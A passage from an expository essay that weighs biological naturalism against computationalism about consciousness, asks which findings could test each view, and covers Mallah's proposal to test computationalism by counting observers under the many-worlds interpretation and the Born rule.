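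Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could support the view that biology is what matters, because replacing living tissue with a device that processed information in the same way would leave the subject's reports unchanged, whatever happened to her experience. Their reasoning is similar to that of the unfolding argument, which Doerig also co-wrote.

On the Type B view, living tissue matters to consciousness because it processes information in unique ways. Experiments can test this, but Klatzmann and Doerig say its supporters have to show both that some kind of processing is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it.

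A neuron's voltage varies continuously, while a digital computer has to round it off. If the brain is chaotic, tiny rounding errors will grow until a simulated brain does something quite different from the original. But the weather is chaotic too, and computers still capture how hurricanes form and how fast they move, even though they can't predict the exact weather a month ahead. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original without losing whatever makes thoughts conscious. A biological naturalist who thinks that chaos matters should predict which chaotic states of the brain go with consciousness and which don't, and test the prediction.

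Klatzmann and Doerig know of no proposal that has met both requirements. Experiments have linked consciousness to how neurons combine signals from their different branches, but nobody has shown that machines couldn't do the same. Nor has anyone shown that consciousness depends on other features of living tissue that may be extremely hard to build into machines.

Type B may also be compatible with computationalism, which doesn't say that silicon can carry out the right computation. If only living tissue can, both views could be true. The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a view like this, which they call biological computationalism. According to Closer To Truth, they think consciousness depends on a biological kind of computation.

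Whether the two views are compatible depends partly on what we call computation. If consciousness requires continuous processes, and only Turing machines compute, then computationalism is false. But Mallah's definition of implementation allows continuous quantities and differential equations, so his version of computationalism could include many processes that Seth calls non-computational.

### Whether the division is fair to Seth and Block

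Klatzmann and Doerig say they don't aim to classify existing views, but they cite Block for the idea behind one version of Type A, that two systems can match in their computations but differ in the underlying processes. This idea fits Block's distinction between roles and realizers. But Block also suggests ways electrochemical signals might work better than purely electrical ones. If these advantages let brains do something that other systems can't, his view could belong to Type B.

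It is also unclear where computation stops. Two artificial neurons might send the same signals but move charged atoms differently. They match if we describe only the signals, but not if we also describe the atoms. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block admits that the realizers might themselves be computational, but argues that at some smaller scale we will reach something that isn't. If that is where he locates consciousness, and it has no effect on the signals, his view is Type A, and Klatzmann and Doerig are right that reports couldn't support it. But Block claims only that the view is as plausible as its rival, and the lack of a test doesn't refute that.

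Klatzmann and Doerig's division between what biology does and what it is made of fits Seth's view less well, because they treat what biology does as information processing. Metabolism is something cells do, but it isn't obviously information processing. Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on processes like metabolism, and he leaves open whether to understand them as functions or as intrinsic properties of living matter.

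Klatzmann and Doerig call their division of biological naturalists into Type A and Type B exhaustive, since every biological naturalist must either accept or deny that living tissue has unique ways of processing information. But someone who accepts this might still think that consciousness depends on something else. Seth seems free to hold both that silicon can't process information exactly as a brain does and that it would lack consciousness because it has no metabolism. That position fits neither type as Klatzmann and Doerig describe them.

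Their practical point still applies to Seth. If nobody can change a neuron's metabolism and its signals separately, people's reports won't show which change affected their experience. He would have to predict some difference in what people report, as Klatzmann and Doerig ask.

But computationalism has the same limit, since a silicon copy's reports can't show that it is conscious either. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could be true, but they conclude that everyone should try to find out which kinds of information processing matter to consciousness. This plan is sensible because reports can help with it, but it assumes that information processing is what matters.

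### Findings that would move each side

Some possible findings would be evidence about computationalism itself, while others would count only against a particular version of one view or the other.

| Finding | What it would support | Could reports reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A change in the cells alters experience while all the brain's signals stay the same | Biological naturalism | No, because the signals that produce the reports would also stay the same |
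| A change in the cells alters experience while a computation named in advance stays the same | The view that this computation isn't enough for consciousness | Yes |
| An artificial part does everything that a piece of brain tissue does | The view that such processing isn't unique to living things | They could show that the part works, but not whether it contributes to experience |
| Small details inside cells add nothing to predictions of the brain's larger patterns of activity | The view that we can separate what a brain does from its cells | Recordings would show this without reports |
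| A machine that has never encountered first-person descriptions starts to describe its own point of view | Computationalism, to some extent | Yes, if an unconscious machine would be unlikely to do this |

The difference between the first two rows matters. Seth mentions the biochemist Nick Lane's suggestion that mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, help to produce conscious states through their electromagnetic fields. Lane also suggests that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes that generate these fields. Suppose a drug weakened the fields but left a patient's neurons all sending their usual signals. The patient would go on talking normally, and nobody would have reason to think that her experience had gone. If she stopped talking, her neurons must have changed their signals, and a computationalist could say that the drug had interrupted the computation.

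Researchers could do better by choosing which computation to test beforehand. Suppose workspace theorists specified exactly what counts as broadcasting, and a drug then made pictures disappear from people's experience while their brains kept broadcasting information about the pictures. People could report the disappearance because other brain signals could still change. Unless the measurements were wrong, this would show that broadcasting isn't enough for consciousness.

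A single result like this wouldn't refute computationalism, since a more detailed computation might still be enough. But suppose the same thing happened with one computation after another, and each time researchers correctly predicted from the state of the mitochondria when experience would vanish, while computationalists revised their theory only afterwards. That would be good evidence that mitochondria matter, though it wouldn't show whether they matter in themselves or through some computation nobody had yet described. If changes in the cells affected experience only when they disrupted a computation that someone had specified in advance, the evidence would instead favour the view that this computation is what matters.

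Seth describes new measures that could help with the fourth row by testing whether knowing the small details of a system improves predictions of its larger patterns. In a properly working computer it doesn't, because engineers designed the computer that way. If the same were true of brains, it would weaken Seth's argument that a brain's functions are inseparable from its cells, but it wouldn't show that the cells make no difference to experience.

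Block suggested the test in the last row and thinks passing it would carry some weight. The test avoids the problem that language models learn to talk about experience from people. But a machine might start talking this way because it was useful for keeping track of its own states, and a Type A theorist would expect the right processing to produce the same words without any experience.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch is more hopeful about research on biological theories. According to *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"*, a post that is itself pessimistic, he thinks that testing them systematically could support either biological naturalism or computationalism, and so tell us more about whether AI is conscious. His hope seems reasonable for theories that name a biological property and predict how it will change what people report, because tests could show such a theory to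 be wrong. Klatzmann and Doerig find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature is crucial.

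## Whether counting minds in physics could test computationalism

Brain scans and people's reports can't separate a computation from the living tissue that runs it. In 2007 Mallah proposed looking for evidence in ordinary physics experiments instead. If computations produce observers, a theory of physics and a definition of implementation should together predict how many observers see each result of an experiment. We could then check whether the results we see are the ones most observers would see.

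Suppose three computers each run a conscious program, and only two of the programs are identical. Somebody who knows only that she is one of the three minds should assign a probability of 2/3 to being one of the identical pair. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, treats counting minds in this way as the natural method for deriving probabilities from computationalism.

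Counting minds tests very little in everyday life, because each person finds out only once which observer they are. Even if female brains produced three quarters of all human experience, a person could check only their own sex, which is a single data point. Mallah thinks quantum experiments put us in a similar position, except that we can repeat them as often as we like.

### Many worlds and the Born rule

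In quantum mechanics, a wavefunction assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible arrangement of particles. If a particle could set off either of two detectors, the wavefunction has a part for each result. Textbooks usually say that only one result happens, at random. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both happen. The wavefunction separates into branches and, as *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) explains, a version of the observer in each branch sees a different result.

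Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared amplitude of its branch, or the sum of the squared amplitudes if several branches contain it. Experiments have confirmed this rule very well. But if every result happens, it is unclear what these numbers are probabilities of.

Mallah's answer, the Many Computations Interpretation, is that observers are implementations of conscious computations. He calls the amount of consciousness that has a given observation its measure:

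probability of seeing A = measure of observations of A ÷ total measure

The simplest assumption is that measure is proportional to the number of implementations.

Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation might prefer to add the Born rule as an extra law. Mallah objects that the wavefunction and the correct theory of consciousness may already imply a different rule, in which case the extra law would contradict the rest of the theory.

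Suppose an experiment produces three branches with the same amplitude, 1/√3. The observer sees A in two of them, which differ only in some detail she hasn't noticed, and B in the third. By the Born rule, the probability of A is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. But if we count each type of observation once, however many branches contain it, A and B each have probability 1/2.

Physicists can easily tell these predictions apart. In 300 repetitions, the Born rule predicts about 200 occurrences of A, and the other rule predicts about 150. Chance would rarely move either number by more than 25. Real experiments agree with the Born rule.

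Counting branches also gives 2/3 here, but only because the amplitudes are equal. If there were just two branches, with squared amplitudes of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, counting them would give 1/2.

| Experiment | Born rule | Count each type of observation once | Count each branch once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal branches, two showing A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two unequal branches, one showing A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

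Counting branches has another problem. If an observer's measure doubled every time her world branched, people in later years would have enormously more measure than people in earlier ones. Mallah points out that he would then have been very unlikely to find himself writing in 2007 rather than, say, 2017. An acceptable count must therefore keep an observer's total measure roughly steady over time, as well as give the Born rule.

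### What each outcome would mean

Mallah allows three outcomes. If counting implementations in the wavefunction gives the Born rule, this would strongly support many worlds and the computationalist account of observers together. If it gives a rule that experiments contradict, we need either new physics or, more radically, a new philosophy of mind. (His blog post *The Computationalist approach to Measure* (2011) adds that the count might differ from the Born rule very slightly. In theory this would allow a direct experiment, but the difference would probably be too small to measure.)

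The new physics would have to change the number of observers. The pilot wave interpretation, an alternative to many worlds, adds a single set of particles that the wavefunction guides. This wouldn't help a computationalist, because the wavefunction would still carry out all its computations, which would vastly outnumber those of the particles. Adding infinitely many sets of particles could work, since the proportion of sets in each branch would match the Born rule. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) describes a similar model in which each branch can contain many worlds, and counting these worlds gives the right probabilities.

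Mallah's example of the new philosophy of mind is a proposal by the physicist Don Page in which special laws connect the wavefunction directly to experience. Page can write the Born rule into these laws. Mallah finds this implausible because the laws would have no effect on what anyone's brain does, so people would write the same laboratory reports even if the laws didn't exist.

If the prediction were wrong, we wouldn't know what to change. To get the prediction, we have to assume that many worlds is true, that the wave equation is exactly right, that we have the correct definition of implementation and that we know how to count. Any of these auxiliary assumptions could be the mistake, as with the anaesthetised patient who seemed to run the computation for pain. Mallah would rather change the physics, because he thinks the simplicity of computationalism may matter more than the simplicity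 of many worlds. Someone who already doubted computationalism could just as consistently give it up and keep the physics.

A correct prediction also might not favour computationalism over biological naturalism. In every branch where a physicist reads a detector, a living brain runs the computation. A biological naturalist could count living brains instead of computations and, using the same counting method, might get the same probabilities. The result would favour computationalism only if some reason for counting computations that way didn't apply equally to brains.

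### Two minds or three

Counting the minds in even three computers is harder than it seems. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) argues that if functionalism is true, copying a mind produces three minds, or perhaps only one, but not two.

Pruss starts with a mind, A, made of parts that each have a list of possible states, and puts an exact copy, A\*, far away. He then treats each part of A and its twin in A\* as a single joint part. The joint part is in a given state when both twins are in that state, and it is broken if they ever differ. Since A and A\* work deterministically and receive the same inputs, they never differ. The joint parts therefore form a third system, A\*\*, that goes through the same states as A, with the same connections. If functionalism is true, anything organised like A is a mind, including A\*\*.

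We might reply that one mind can't contain another. But if this principle rules out A and A\*, only one mind is left. Pruss thinks the principle can't rule out A\*\* either. He says that if a miniature person replaced a tiny part of somebody's brain and reliably did the same job, the brain would still be a mind, even though it would contain another one.

A more natural objection is that A\*\* isn't one system, because nothing connects its halves. So Pruss adds a man called Black, who watches both halves and will blow them up if they differ. They never do, so Black never acts. It is hard to believe that he creates an extra mind just by watching and being ready to act. Pruss concludes that standard functionalism is false, although he has no version of the argument for minds with random parts.

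If Pruss is right about what functionalism implies, the computationalist's predictions depend on how many minds identical computers contain, which experiments can't determine. In the example of the three computers, the identical pair could contain one, two or three minds, so the probability of being one of those minds would be 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4, respectively.

Other philosophers count minds differently. *Quantity of experience* defends the ordinary view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, but argues that a computer with unreliable parts could have a fractional number of experiences. Monton and Goldberg (2006) argue in *The problem of the many minds* that each working brain has infinitely many minds, based on assumptions about the points of matter inside particles.

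Mallah's independence rules don't exclude A\*\*, because its parts don't overlap and carry no hidden record of one another. But he has a further counting rule that handles it. In one version, we count the largest set of implementations that could each have started in any state, whatever states the others started in. A and A\* could have started in different states, but A\*\* can't be in any state unless both of them are in it too. The largest independent set therefore has two members, which matches common sense.

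He needs such a rule for single computers too. Suppose a computer's switches can be set to any whole number from −100 to 100, but the machine uses only +7 and −7, for 1 and 0. A mapping could recognise only settings of size 7, or sizes 7 and 12, or any other selection of sizes that includes 7. There are 2^99 such selections, and each gives a legitimate implementation. If we counted them all, widening the range of the switches would multiply the machine's consciousness, and Mallah notes that it could then demand as many votes as a large population. These implementations can't be in different states from one another, so his rule counts them as one.

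### Bringing the amplitude back

This sensible rule seems to give the wrong probabilities. Doubling a branch's amplitude doubles every part of the wave in that branch but leaves the pattern of causes and effects unchanged, so it doesn't seem to add implementations. In the experiment with two unequal branches, A and B would apparently each get a probability of 1/2. In his 2011 post, Mallah reports that the ways of counting he finds most natural apparently don't give the Born rule.

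In his 2007 paper, Mallah explores several ways to make amplitude matter. One is to divide each branch into independent pieces with equal squared amplitude. If each piece has a squared amplitude of 1/300, the branch that shows A has 200 pieces and the branch that shows B has 100. The ratio stays at 2 to 1 as we make the pieces smaller and smaller. This agrees with the Born rule, but only because we made the pieces equal in squared amplitude. Mallah says the complaint that he chose the method to get this answer is "not without merit". He claims only that computationalism could be compatible with the Born rule, not that it implies it.

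We have to make some such choice if the number of implementations is infinite, because the ratio of two infinite collections depends on how we count them. For example, if we list the whole numbers as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them seem to be even, but if we list two odd numbers before each even one, only a third do.

A more ambitious idea is that faint random waves fill the whole space of possible arrangements, so an implementation has to use a large enough region of that space to stand out from the noise. If a branch has amplitude A and the noise has strength n, then in a region of volume V the signal grows as A × V, while the noise grows only as n × √V. The smallest usable region is therefore proportional to n²/A², and the number of regions that fit into the branch is proportional to A²/n². Doubling the amplitude quadruples the number of implementations, as the Born rule requires, without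 the square being assumed.

But this works only if the noise is equally strong everywhere. If it comes from other branches, it will be weaker in unusual places. If engineers launched a rocket only when an experiment showed A, the branch with the rocket would have fewer similar branches near it. It would therefore have less noise and more implementations, so launching the rocket would make A more likely. Mallah tentatively concludes that this version fails. Noise left over from the beginning of the universe might be more even, but there is no independent evidence that it has the right form. Random noise might also occasionally form brains, which could outnumber ordinary observers.

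In his 2014 paper, Mallah also considers giving more weight to implementations in physically larger parts of a system. This might explain why a branch with a larger amplitude counts for more, but not why the weight should be the square of the amplitude. He says the proposal "assumes what it is meant to explain".

Fitting the method to the answer is a greater danger here than it was in defining implementation, because few cases like the kitchen scale could show that a weighting is wrong. All the implementations really exist, and we can't observe how much consciousness each one has. Mallah hopes that researchers will one day have independent reasons to prefer the criteria that give the Born rule.

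### Whether anyone needs to count

Many supporters of the many-worlds interpretation try to derive the Born rule without counting observers. If one of them succeeded, the rule would hold whether or not computationalism was true, so a computationalist who got the same answer by counting observers would gain little support for computationalism.

The philosopher David Wallace argues that a rational person in a branching world must care about her future branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes. He rejects counting branches because they have no definite number. Mallah answers that computations might have a definite number even if branches don't. He adds that if probabilities did depend on an undefined number, they would be undefined too, and wouldn't have to follow the Born rule.

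Mallah also rejects one of Wallace's principles of rationality, that a person should prefer whatever all her future selves will prefer. In his example, Bob can either inherit $1 million or split into two copies who inherit $500,000 each. Every future Bob would prefer the million, but Bob could reasonably choose to split because he values the additional life. Mallah thinks the principle holds only if the total amount of consciousness never changes, and that assuming this comes close to assuming the Born rule.

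Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, objects to any kind of counting. Randall argues that if the wavefunction is what is real, probabilities shouldn't depend on which variables we use to describe it, and that only squared amplitude meets this condition. Mallah doesn't accept the condition, because his definition of implementation already requires describing particles by their positions.

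According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), critics discredited the branch-counting arguments of the 1970s, but Simon Saunders revived the idea in 2021 with a rule that gives equal probabilities to branches of equal amplitude. The paper argues that this rule doesn't follow from quantum mechanics or from Saunders's own account of probability. Mallah's use of equal pieces has much the same weakness.

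Mallah has become no more certain. In 2007 he concluded that the Born rule might follow from computationalism under certain assumptions, but that it was unclear whether it must. In 2011 he said his difficulties weren't enough to disprove many worlds, though they were a reason to look for modified physics, and in 2014 he called the weighting of computations an open question. In *Ontology & Quantum Mechanics*, he says he still tends to support both many worlds and computationalism, and intends to write another paper on applying one to the other. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops a separate computationalist interpretation, which starts from beliefs about which computations the physical world carries out.
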